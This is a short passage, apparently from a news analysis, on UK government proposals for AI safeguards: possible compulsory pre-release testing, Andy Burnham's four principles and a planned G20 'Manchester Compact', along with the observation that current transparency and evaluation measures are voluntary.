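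Ministers have not ruled out a law. Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that he would consider compulsory testing before release if it became the right way to protect the public. On 30 November Burnham said AI was approaching a "tipping point" when he appeared before the committee of senior MPs that questions the prime minister about government policy. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards he wants: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027.

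Three of these safeguards would need someone with the power to check a developer and act on the findings. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, so both are voluntary for now. An international agreement would take at least another year, and Britain would still have to decide which of its bodies should enforce it.
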